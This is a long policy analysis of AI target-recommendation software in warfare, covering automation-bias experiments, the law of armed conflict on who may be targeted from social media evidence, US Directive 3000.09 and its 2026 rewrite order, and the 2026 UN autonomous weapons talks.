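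It is reasonable to follow a partner who seems better at the task, and the online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Those ratings were wrong, but the participants couldn't correct them because nobody told them whether they had been right. Holbrook and colleagues point out that armies can face the same problem. If an army presumes that the people it kills are combatants unless someone proves otherwise, its records will make poor software look reliable.

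More reassuringly, participants were less willing to change their minds after judging the people below to be civilians than after judging them to be enemies, so the robot swayed them more often when it favored restraint. This might not hold in a real war, since the participants had no comrades to protect and no orders to find more targets.

The West Point cadets, who could compare the aircraft with a guide, rarely followed wrong advice, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on and usually followed the robot. The two kinds of experiment also differ in their participants and tasks, so one cause can't be assumed to explain the whole difference. But an officer who sees a threat score without the messages and contacts behind it is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

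*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on a moral judgment, where there was no factual answer to check. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser in a command simulation, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians on a five-point scale. After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets changed their answers. The share was almost the same for the robot (49 percent) and the human (48 percent). When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 changed again.

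No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the result suggests that software could influence how many civilian deaths an officer accepts, as well as whom the officer regards as a fighter. It also suggests that this influence isn't unique to machines.

Only the cadets in these studies had military training, and they were training to be officers rather than working as analysts. Holbrook's participants were students and members of the public, and Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general population. None of the experiments used social media posts or threat scores, or tested participants during a night shift in a real targeting cell.

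### Explanations and other remedies

One remedy is to make the software explain its proposals. In a passage that Deveraux quotes, C. Anthony Pfaff, director of the War College's Strategic Studies Institute, argues that explainability is likely more important than accuracy for trustworthy targeting software. His reason is that it lets commanders assess the risk and adjust their controls.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The explanations didn't make decisions any more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. An explanation such as "shares 14 contacts with known members" might have the same effect, since it sounds like evidence but doesn't identify the contacts. The analyst could investigate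 a list of the contacts with the messages attached.

Numbers can influence even people who mean to think for themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people's decisions were no more accurate after they saw a risk score. They anchored on the score, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew.

A better remedy may be to change the order of the work. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They base this partly on an experiment about planning healthy meals, a very different task from choosing military targets. An analyst could read the file, record a judgment and only then see the score. If the judgment and the score disagreed, the case would go to a second analyst. This would take longer than confirming a score, so an army under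 time pressure probably wouldn't do it unless a rule required it.

More accurate software won't necessarily solve the problem of automation bias either. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has agreed with 500 correct proposals may therefore be less likely to notice a wrong one.

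### Whether limits should reach the software

Article 36 now wants rules for the software that proposes targets as well as for the weapon. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place, and to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. It also argues that people have a right to refuse the use of their personal data in such systems, and that companies should have to protect this right.

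Guyot and Moyes's best argument is that, in practice, AI has brought more attacks with "scant human evaluation". They are replying to some governments' claim that AI could protect civilians, and they add that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh harm that has already happened. Human Rights Watch takes a similar view of limits on decision support.

A right to refuse would mostly affect data that companies hold or sell. It would do little about data that an army intercepts or takes from a seized phone, because an army is unlikely to let suspected enemies opt out of its intelligence files. A complete halt could also remove useful software, such as a program that warns when a proposed target is next to a hospital. Guyot and Moyes partly allow for this, since their long-term demand is that AI should not be the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. But they don't explain how to tell whether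 a score was the primary basis. An officer who looks at the score and then finds three facts that agree with it may sincerely believe that it wasn't.

Defenders of autonomous weapons mostly focus on what happens after launch. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, argued in *No One at the Controls* (2012) that the United States may need weapons that attack without a human operator, because enemies will jam the links that remote control depends on and combat may become too fast for people. He thought such weapons could be lawful if commanders restricted where and how they used them. Jamming in Ukraine has since made the military part of his argument much stronger.

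Deveraux argues that people "are always in control" of autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. On this view, the usual question of whether a human is in the loop puts too much weight on the last seconds of an attack. Deveraux proposes four pillars for American policy:

- Certification would require special training for everyone who plans or launches attacks with these weapons.
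- Authority would establish which level of command may release which weapon, without reserving every decision for the most senior officials.
- Restrictions would include a planning checklist, with flight paths, engagement areas and a maximum time without human contact.
- Accountability would make commanders answer for unintended attacks, with investigations and a shared database of mishaps.

These are sensible requirements, and the checklist is more concrete than most of what campaigners or governments have proposed. The claim that people are always in control is weaker. Deveraux wants to redefine the loop to include everything from design to use, "precluding the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". Every weapon would then be under human control by definition, even a landmine that kills a farmer after 30 years, so the term could no longer be used to distinguish a careful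 attack from a reckless one.

Deveraux's argument also unintentionally supports Article 36. If human control lies mainly in the decisions before launch, software that shapes those decisions needs at least as much scrutiny as the weapon. The proposed checklist covers the weapon's flight and targets but not the quality of the intelligence. A certified commander could complete every item and still send the weapon to an address that came from a misread post.

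King thinks autonomous weapons get too much attention. He argues that scholars have extrapolated from drone demonstrations to a future for which there can be no evidence yet, and he looks instead at what armed forces have done with AI. One of his cases is the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which in 2022 used AI to help Ukraine find Russian targets, many of which Ukrainian forces then hit with artillery or rockets. The other is a British Army operation to organise COVID-19 testing in Liverpool. In both cases, AI helped mainly by combining data so that people could direct their efforts better.

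Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, similarly write that weapons completely beyond human control are largely a conceptual possibility, while Deveraux calls autonomous weapons "a technological reality". These statements are compatible because drones that choose which fuel tank to hit after launch already exist, but people still decide to build such drones and choose where to send them. King's point about data is a good reason to extend the debate on human control to the software that commanders use every day.

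### One fault in many weapons

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that every copy of a weapon may have the same flaw, so many could fail in the same way before anyone can intervene. A low average error rate can hide this risk. Soldiers also make mistakes, but different soldiers usually make different ones.

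Suppose 100 soldiers each have a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. On average they will make one mistake a day, and if their errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. Now suppose 100 identical drones share a fault, such as a target profile that also matches a new kind of ambulance, and each day there is a 1 percent chance that conditions trigger it in all of them. The average is still one mistake a day, but on 99 days out of 100 there are none, and on the other day there are 100.

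Real cases fall between these extremes, since soldiers can share a false belief and identical drones receive different sensor data. The warning also applies to decision support. If a model gives too much weight to membership of a large chat group, it raises the score of everyone in the group, and a hundred officers will all receive the same error. Human review would keep the error from affecting every case only if some of those officers had other evidence and acted on it.

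Engineers can correct a fault in every copy of shared software within hours, while an army needs months to retrain thousands of soldiers. But someone has to notice the fault first, and a mistaken threat score is much easier to miss than a crashed aircraft.

### Whether machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers

Supporters of autonomy often reply that people are a poor standard. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot could hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it doesn't have to protect itself. Soldiers also get tired, seek revenge and misread what they see. The claim is worth testing properly, because banning software that made fewer mistakes would lead to more civilian deaths.

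A fair test would compare people working alone, software working alone and people working with the software on the same cases. Each would have the information and time available in war. Investigators outside the targeting process would have to establish who was really a combatant, because otherwise the test would only measure agreement with the army's files. The cases would also need to include people who had fled their homes, borrowed phones or tried to deceive the software.

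The test would be large but manageable. It would need about 1,350 civilians per group, with separate cases for each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in false positives from 10 to 7 percent. It should also count the attacks that follow, because software that halves the error rate but makes ten times as many attacks possible would cause five times as many wrongful attacks.

No public study makes this comparison for targets proposed from social media data, or for any wartime system that scores people. The reported check of Lavender's list had no human comparison group, and in its study of Somalia, Airwars couldn't separate the software's effect from that of other changes. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people with the Maven system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they give no rate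 of wrongful attacks for either group.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested a narrower task, finding and classifying undersea threats with software that points out possible ones. At times of day when participants were alert, the software didn't improve their performance. Their detection with the software didn't get worse as they tired, which could help on a long shift, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

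Machines may well outperform soldiers at some parts of targeting, such as recognising a particular model of tank in a clear image. But success at that is little evidence that they can tell whether a man who posts about a militia also fights for it. An army could do most of the necessary testing of that skill on its old case files, without attacking anyone, if it had first found out whom its past strikes had killed.

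## What the law of armed conflict says about targeting from posts

Under the law of armed conflict, an army may deliberately attack a person only because of their place in a fighting force or what they are doing at the time. Some posts are evidence of one or the other, but few are enough by themselves. Praising a militia online does not make someone a lawful target, however much it raises their threat score.

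### Who an army may attack

In a war between states, members of the armed forces are lawful targets for as long as they serve, whatever their job. The exceptions are medical and religious staff, and anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Almost everyone else is a civilian. Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

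Fighters are harder to define in a war against an armed group, which rarely keeps a public list of members. The best-known attempt to define them is *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) after five meetings with 40 to 50 legal experts. It isn't binding, and the ICRC presents it as its own view rather than the experts' consensus. Under the guidance, people belong to an armed group only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning their lasting role includes preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. A trained and equipped recruit counts as a member even before their first attack. The group's politicians, fundraisers and weapons smugglers normally remain civilians.

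Melzer rejects "abstract affiliation" and family ties as tests of membership because they are prone to error and abuse. Threat scores rely heavily on both. A reported check suggested that about 90 percent of the people on Lavender's list were affiliated with Hamas. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't establish how many were lawful targets, because a ministry clerk is a civilian unless the clerk also fights.

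Under the rule, a cook in a state's army is a lawful target, but a cook who works for an armed group is not. Governments can reasonably object to this unequal treatment, but a state's army has formal membership and uniforms to show who belongs to it. Without a test based on what people do, an army could treat almost anyone who helps an armed group as a fighter.

### The Red Cross's three criteria

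A civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three of the ICRC's criteria:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected people and objects. The harm doesn't have to happen.
- Direct causation: the act would cause that harm in a single step, or is an integral part of a particular operation that would.
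- Belligerent nexus: the act is specifically designed to help one side in the conflict and harm the other. Self-defence against unlawful violence doesn't count.

The causation requirement excludes the most people from direct participation in hostilities. A civilian who loads bombs onto an aircraft for a particular raid participates directly, even if the raid is the next day and nobody has chosen the targets yet, but one who takes the same bombs to a storehouse for unspecified later use does not.

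Some of the experts feared that the criteria's wording on military harm was so wide that armies might read it as permission to kill civilians without military need, while others found the causation test too narrow. The experts disagreed about people who build improvised bombs, whom Melzer treats as indirect participants while the bomb is still in the workshop. Some also dissented on recruiters and trainers.

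In *Totality of the Circumstances*, Krebsbach (2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach with that of the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, which weighs the circumstances of each case together. The *Manual*'s approach gives a commander more discretion over whether to target a bomb-maker, but its outcomes are harder to predict, and it would be harder to write into software than a fixed test.

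Lawyers also disagree about how long civilians who take part in fighting lose their protection from attack. Under the ICRC's reading, a civilian who joins an attack at night regains protection on returning to ordinary life, and may lose it again the next night. Critics call this a "revolving door". Melzer defends it for people who fight occasionally, because nobody can reliably predict whether they will fight again. He does not defend it for members of armed groups, whom an army may attack for as long as they have a combat function. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court took a broader view of when civilians lose protection, holding that a civilian who has joined a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of hostile acts has no protection during the short rests between them.

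### Four posts from one town

Suppose that analysts find four posts from people in a town near the front.

A woman posts that the local militia's fighters are heroes. Her post is an opinion and doesn't directly harm anyone's military operations. Melzer classes even organised political propaganda as sustaining a war without being part of the hostilities. A court might convict her if her country bans such praise, but no army may attack her for it. If analysts had good evidence that she also commanded a unit, that evidence would make her a target, and the post would add almost nothing.

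A man edits and publishes propaganda videos full-time for a militia. Even if his work matters a great deal to the militia, he is still a civilian unless his role also includes hostile acts, such as scouting enemy positions while filming. Recruiting for a specific planned attack could also count as a hostile act, because it may form part of that attack. A soldier who made the same videos in a state's press unit would be a lawful target because he is a soldier. The civilian editor could still lawfully be killed in an attack on fighters who share his building, if the expected harm to civilians was not excessive.

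Another man posts a photograph of himself in army uniform. This could contribute to a lawful attack, since an army may attack enemy soldiers even when they are off duty. Analysts would have to show that the man they have located is the man in the picture, that the uniform belongs to the armed forces, that he isn't a medic or a chaplain, and that he still serves, which they can't tell from an old photograph. Discharged soldiers are civilians, and so are reservists who have returned to civilian life. A militia uniform can also be evidence of a combat function, but a man who trained with the militia and then went home is a civilian until it calls him back.

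The last post, a live report that six tanks are crossing the bridge, is the only one of the four that might itself be direct participation. Melzer writes that an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who uses a phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force would probably be participating directly. The experts also discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building to tell attackers where troops were hiding. Whether she was participating directly depended on how important her information was to a particular attack.

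A public post is more ambiguous than a call to an air force. The writer may want to help a militia's gunners, warn the neighbours or report the news. Repeated messages to the gunners just before they fire would be strong evidence of direct participation in hostilities, but a message telling a neighbourhood group which road to avoid would not be, even if the gunners read it. Analysts would need to know who received the information, what it was for and whether it formed part of a specific operation.

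Even if posting the report was direct participation in hostilities, the writer loses protection only while taking part, including any preparation and return that belong to the same act. By the time software has collected the post, translated it and raised the writer's score, the writer may have stopped taking part and regained protection. To attack the writer an hour later, a commander would need evidence that the writer was still taking part or had a continuous combat function in the militia.

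Melzer adds that if the enemy firmly controls the area around the restaurant, its troops may be able to capture the caller without extra risk. In that case, he argues, they should not kill the caller. The experts were sharply divided on this, though Israel's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in the 2006 case.

A building is a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The American airmen who attacked the Islamic State headquarters in 2015 therefore didn't need to establish the legal status of the man who boasted about it, though they still had to consider civilians inside or nearby.

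### Doubt and the duty to check

An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. Melzer applies the same presumption when it is unclear whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities or has joined an armed group.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones such as the risk to troops sent to gather more information. Sari notes that the negotiators rejected an absolute duty to ensure that targets were military. An honest mistake is therefore not automatically a violation, but an attacker who skips an available check may violate the rule even if the target turns out to be a fighter.

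Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target fits a legal category, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one in the file. Software that collects posts helps mainly with gathering information. National manuals and expert guidance that Sari cites show how much remains:

- Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent ones. A score that combines posts, contacts and locations from one phone would meet this badly.
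- An expert manual on air and missile warfare tells attackers to consider enemy disinformation, which would include planted posts.
- Under the American manual, being a male of military age is not enough to make someone a target.

The reported check that Lavender's targets were male could catch a case of mistaken identity, but it could not show whether a correctly identified target was a fighter.

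International judges have also insisted on evidence about the particular target. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the trial court looked for credible intelligence on the specific target and found none. In another case, appeal judges refused to accept that the character of the zones made the attacks there lawful. So an army that learns from posts that a district supports the enemy must still establish who or what in the district it may attack.

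### How much certainty, and whether a score can supply it

States and lawyers disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Sari compares several standards:

| Where it comes from | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary, 1987 | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| United Kingdom | The benefit of the doubt applies only where doubt is "substantial" |
| Norway | It is more likely than not that the target is lawful |
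| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond "mere speculation" |

Many lawyers consider the ICRC commentary's standard unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Only Norway's standard can easily be expressed as a number. In the hypothetical territory where 36 percent of marked people were combatants, the software's mark alone would not meet Norway's standard.

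Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty, because the level required depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a wrong identification. Melzer similarly considers how urgent the decision is and what harm an error would cause. By that reasoning, a soldier under fire can act on less information than a planner who has days to examine a list. Social media data usually reaches the planner, so it should usually have to meet the higher standard.

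A score could contribute to that certainty if the army had tested the software on people like those it now scores. But even a well-tested score would mostly estimate how closely a person resembles known members, while the legal question is whether the person has a combat function or is participating now. The ICRC argues that no quantitative formula can capture such judgments.

Sari is more open to machines, arguing that a weapon gives effect to the presumption of civilian status if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a level that a reasonable commander would accept. This is persuasive for an enemy air-defence radar, because the signal the weapon detects identifies the radar as a target. It's much less persuasive for a person chosen from social media data, since matching a stored face is no evidence that the person fights. A confidence score may justify further investigation,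 but someone still has to find out what the person does.

### What "select" means when there is already a list

Sari uses the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, to show how people and a weapon can share the work of selecting a target. People decide that certain hostile radars are lawful targets and store their signals in the weapon. The Harpy then circles over an area, compares the signals it detects with the stored ones and dives at a radar whose signal matches. It breaks off the attack if the radar goes silent.

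The duty to verify concerns the particular radar, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete it at launch, before the Harpy has found one. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgments, and must therefore assess every possible strike when they activate the weapon. Sari replies that unless machines may do part of the verification, this view would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself doesn't draw.

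That dilemma is slightly oversimplified. A commander who sends a Harpy over an empty desert where only the enemy has radars has in effect verified whatever it will hit. Sari's point is much stronger in a town. The commander also can't weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage without knowing where the target will be and who will be near it. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send information back to a person, which takes time; make the judgment itself, which few experts think current systems can do; or break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which would make it less useful.

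A target list made beforehand can change whether a weapon counts as autonomous, because the states' description makes an exception for specific targets or groups that people have determined. If software lists 200 suspected fighters and an officer chooses one, confirms the address and sends a weapon there, the weapon isn't autonomous because it doesn't select the target.

If the officer instead loads all 200 faces into a drone and sets it to attack any of those people it finds, it is unclear whether the drone is autonomous. The officer seems to have determined a specific group, so the exception could apply. But the drone would still identify which faces in the crowd are on the list and choose whom to attack and when. Sari takes selection to mean choosing between alternatives, which is a good reason to call this drone autonomous.

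The officer might also have approved the list without reading it. Formally, a person would still have determined the group, although software made every choice. Some states have warned that such rubber-stamping could take weapons outside the definition. Sari responds by reading "select" broadly, to include the identification work before final approval. That would make a nominal approval less decisive, but states would still have to agree on how much review makes the list a human choice.

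Putting a target on an approved list doesn't remove the duty to verify it, whatever the weapon is called. Danish and Norwegian manuals state that the attacker must keep reassessing even a listed target until the attack. Sari argues that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine, the law requires their involvement, other things being equal. When a list is compiled days in advance, there is usually time for people to verify the targets.

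### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. No treaty defines "weapon" for general purposes. The national definitions that Sari collects all refer to the capacity to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Australia's includes intangible devices, so software designed to cause such harm can be a weapon.

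A weapon system also includes the parts the weapon directly needs to work, such as sensors, computers and communication links. A review of a loitering munition should therefore cover its image recognition. Decision-support software is normally not part of a weapon system because it only produces recommendations. On this reading, a state could adopt a system like Lavender without reviewing it as a weapon.

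Sari's point that software feeding an autonomous weapon might count as part of the weapon is one argument for a wider review. Another is that Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, and software that changes how an army chooses its targets is arguably part of a method.

A single review before adoption wouldn't be enough, because a commander could lower the cut-off score or add a new source of posts after the software passes. A useful review would examine the data and the error rates, and the state would repeat it after any such change. Article 36 doesn't prevent states from doing this voluntarily.

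### Privacy law and its military exclusions

Privacy International says that military exceptions in European rules on personal data and AI leave a "regulatory vacuum". The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation excludes defence and national security, and its AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for those purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has a similar exclusion.

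A company that collects personal data for ordinary business doesn't escape data protection law just by having a military customer. Clearview's dispute over its British fine shows that regulators may still pursue such companies. But data protection law does little to control what an army does with the data afterwards.

Privacy International argues that human rights law still applies. Interference with privacy must have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate, and the group believes processing personal data for autonomous weapons currently fails this test. It also warns of effects on free expression and assembly. For example, people might leave a chat group if they thought membership could raise their threat score. The group's claim that autonomous weapons depend on vast amounts of personal data is too broad, since a Harpy needs only radar signals, but its argument applies well to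 software that scores people.

The opposing view is that the law of armed conflict governs because states wrote it specifically for war. The International Court of Justice gave this view some support in 1996, when it said that the right to life still applies in hostilities but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. The Hague Regulations of 1907 also permit measures needed to obtain information about the enemy.

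The duty to verify targets may require more surveillance. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, who argues that states must develop the means to gather the information needed for verification, as far as their resources allow.

This view is convincing about the decision to attack but much less so about collecting data. The law of armed conflict has few rules on how long an army may keep the contacts of a whole population, or whether it may pass them to the police. Melzer's guidance also allows human rights law to add restrictions. The duty to verify is a good reason to read a suspect's messages before an attack, but a much weaker reason to keep a permanent file on everyone the suspect knows.

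## National policies and treaty talks

Limits on using social media posts for targeting would mostly have to come from national policy, a new treaty or company terms. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, but almost all of their work concerns the weapon itself, and very little of it would affect a threat score sent to an officer.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, when few governments had any written policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. American officials told other governments in 2018 that no single level of judgment is appropriate for every weapon, and that the phrase doesn't mean manual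 control. For a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, a person's decision to switch it on may be enough.

The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Unless a weapon is exempt, three of them must approve it before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. They check that it works reliably in realistic conditions and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack in the time the commander intended. If they are satisfied, they can approve a weapon that attacks people with nobody supervising it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

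Several kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets.
- Weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment.

The revision of 25 January 2023 kept this structure. It added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and it required AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles. It also replaced "human operator" with "operator", but Sari points out that the directive defines an operator as a person.

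The directive covers software that proposes targets only when it is part of a weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify potential targets and suggest them to its operator, and it is exempt from senior review as long as the operator selects the targets. The directive wouldn't cover a separate program that scored a whole population, because that would be an intelligence tool.

The exemption could also cover a drone loaded with the faces of 200 suspects, if officials accept that approving the list of suspects counts as selecting the targets.

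### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on AI in national security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions.

The White House memorandum on national security AI includes an order to update Directive 3000.09, as Rocco notes in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. The Pentagon had 90 days to do this, according to New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* adds that officials must then review the directive every year.

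The 90 days ended on 3 September, one day before government experts in Geneva adopted their own text on autonomous weapons. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua that summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, says the administration had not published a new directive by late September. The legal news site Mondaq carried a prediction that the update could radically change the American approach. That is possible, but the order to rewrite the directive doesn't show what the new version will allow.

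Another part of the memorandum may matter more for threat scores. New Kerala reports that it rescinds the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. A 2024 framework accompanying that policy treated the use of software to classify someone as a known or suspected terrorist as high-impact if the result could harm the person, and it required agencies to assess and monitor the risks. These rules came much closer to addressing a system like Lavender, which scored Gaza's residents as likely combatants, than anything in Directive 3000.09.

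The memorandum promises new oversight rules and warns against using AI for surveillance. But ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes the protection as one for Americans, and most people whose posts might put them on an American target list live abroad.

### What the experts agreed in September

The CCW experts' report of 4 September 2026 lists possible elements for a future agreement and has no legal force. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on the text. The Netherlands had led the talks.

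The definition depends on what a system can do. In the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explains that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph. The group had considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A drone that can identify, select and attack targets alone therefore meets the definition even if its manufacturer sells it for supervised use. Nigeria's delegate supported the paragraph partly because it focuses on function and isn't tied to a particular technology.

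The same reading leaves out most decision-support software, unless it operates together with a weapon.

The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The July 2026 draft listed four practical measures for human control. It also required developers to test weapons in realistic and changing surroundings, and to make them predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to keep all of these provisions.

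Much of it apparently didn't survive the last day. Tan, citing the *Post*, writes that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed:

- the requirement that systems operate in a predictable and reliable way
- the requirement to consider ethics in their use
- human review, before a strike, of military targets that an AI system had identified

Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that the deletions happened in the final 15 hours. The meeting was closed, with United Nations cameras off and civil society observers outside. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes. The *Post* relied on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. This is decent evidence, but it doesn't include either government's explanation.

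The third deletion is the most important one for social media data. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes the deleted text as a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected. If it had stayed and governments had read it broadly, it might have covered a name that software took from posts and contacts and passed to an autonomous weapon. It probably wouldn't have covered the same name if the software had passed it to a pilot, because the text as a whole is about autonomous weapons. There is also no sign that the requirement set a standard for the review, so a 20-second check might have been enough.

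Türkiye's delegate discussed the report's references to human judgment and control a few hours before adoption, so they were still in the text at that point. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 drone comes from, accepted the report on the understanding that these references create no new legal standard. It also said they don't require direct control throughout a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon could still act alone within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand.

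Türkiye added that nothing in the report should oblige anyone to share source code or training data. The reservation isn't surprising, since every government has military secrets to protect. But an outside investigator could hardly judge a threat score without the training data, which shows whom an army labelled as a fighter.

The limits on targets mostly restate existing law. The December draft prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which is already illegal with any weapon. It also prohibited governments from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. The draft restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, but that restriction had been removed by July.

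The ICRC's account of the July draft mentions no provision on personal data or on software that only advises people. Some delegates may have heard about the subject at a lunchtime side event on 1 September. The programme of the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) lists the event with "Military AI Beyond Weapons" and "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the result fairly generously. The organisation thought the report understated how much governments had agreed on but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. It published this almost three weeks before the *Post* described the last-day deletions.

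### What the Red Cross proposal would stop

The ICRC wants two additions that would go well beyond existing law. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and those whose target profile represents people. The second would restore the restriction to targets that are military by nature.

Together, the two proposals would block nearly every way of using a threat score in an autonomous weapon, though neither mentions social media. The table shows how they would apply to the things a weapon might be set to detect.

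| What the autonomous weapon looks for | Ban on targeting people | Restriction to military objects |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's face | Prohibits it | Also excludes it |
| The suspect's phone signal | Arguably prohibits it, since the phone stands for its owner | Excludes it, unless the phone is military equipment |
| The suspect's private car | Probably doesn't apply | Excludes it |
| The suspect's house | Doesn't apply | Excludes it |
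| A type of tank that appeared in posts | Doesn't apply | Allows it |

Restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would do more to protect civilians from mistakes based on social media posts than the better-known ban. A house or car can become a lawful target because of how someone uses it, but that use can end before the weapon arrives. A tank remains military whatever its crew is doing. Armies could still use posts to decide where to send autonomous weapons against tanks, but a mistake would be less likely to kill a family at home.

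Neither proposal would prevent an officer from reading a suspect's score and ordering an ordinary air strike on his address, as reportedly happened with Lavender's targets.

The ICRC argues for the ban mainly because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on people. They would endanger civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Police forces might also adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Criminals and armed groups could acquire or modify them too.

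Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, wants a slightly wider ban. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that his ban would cover weapons that target people "by design or in practice". The words "in practice" might cover a drone that is officially meant to attack a type of car but that an army uses to kill the drivers.

A serious military objection is that a ban on targeting people would also rule out an autonomous attack on soldiers in a trench far from any civilians, where the danger to others might be small. The ICRC's answer about the wounded and the surrendering still applies there, but a commander who has lost troops because drones were jammed may not find it sufficient. The ban's wording also closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The United States, Russia and China never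 joined that treaty, so they are unlikely to welcome similar wording for drones.

Unpredictable weapons are the other category the ICRC wants to prohibit. The July draft did this in part, by forbidding the use of autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC relied on both that paragraph and the predictability and reliability requirement that American and Russian diplomats reportedly had removed.

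A rule against unpredictable effects could severely restrict the use of live social media posts in targeting. If software kept changing a weapon's search area in response to new posts, the commander who launched it couldn't know where it would attack. The rule might not exclude a fixed list of wrong addresses, because the commander could still predict where the weapon would attack.

### The November conference

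The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, at a conference they hold every five years, to decide what to do with the experts' report. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the experts now have until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Governments will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

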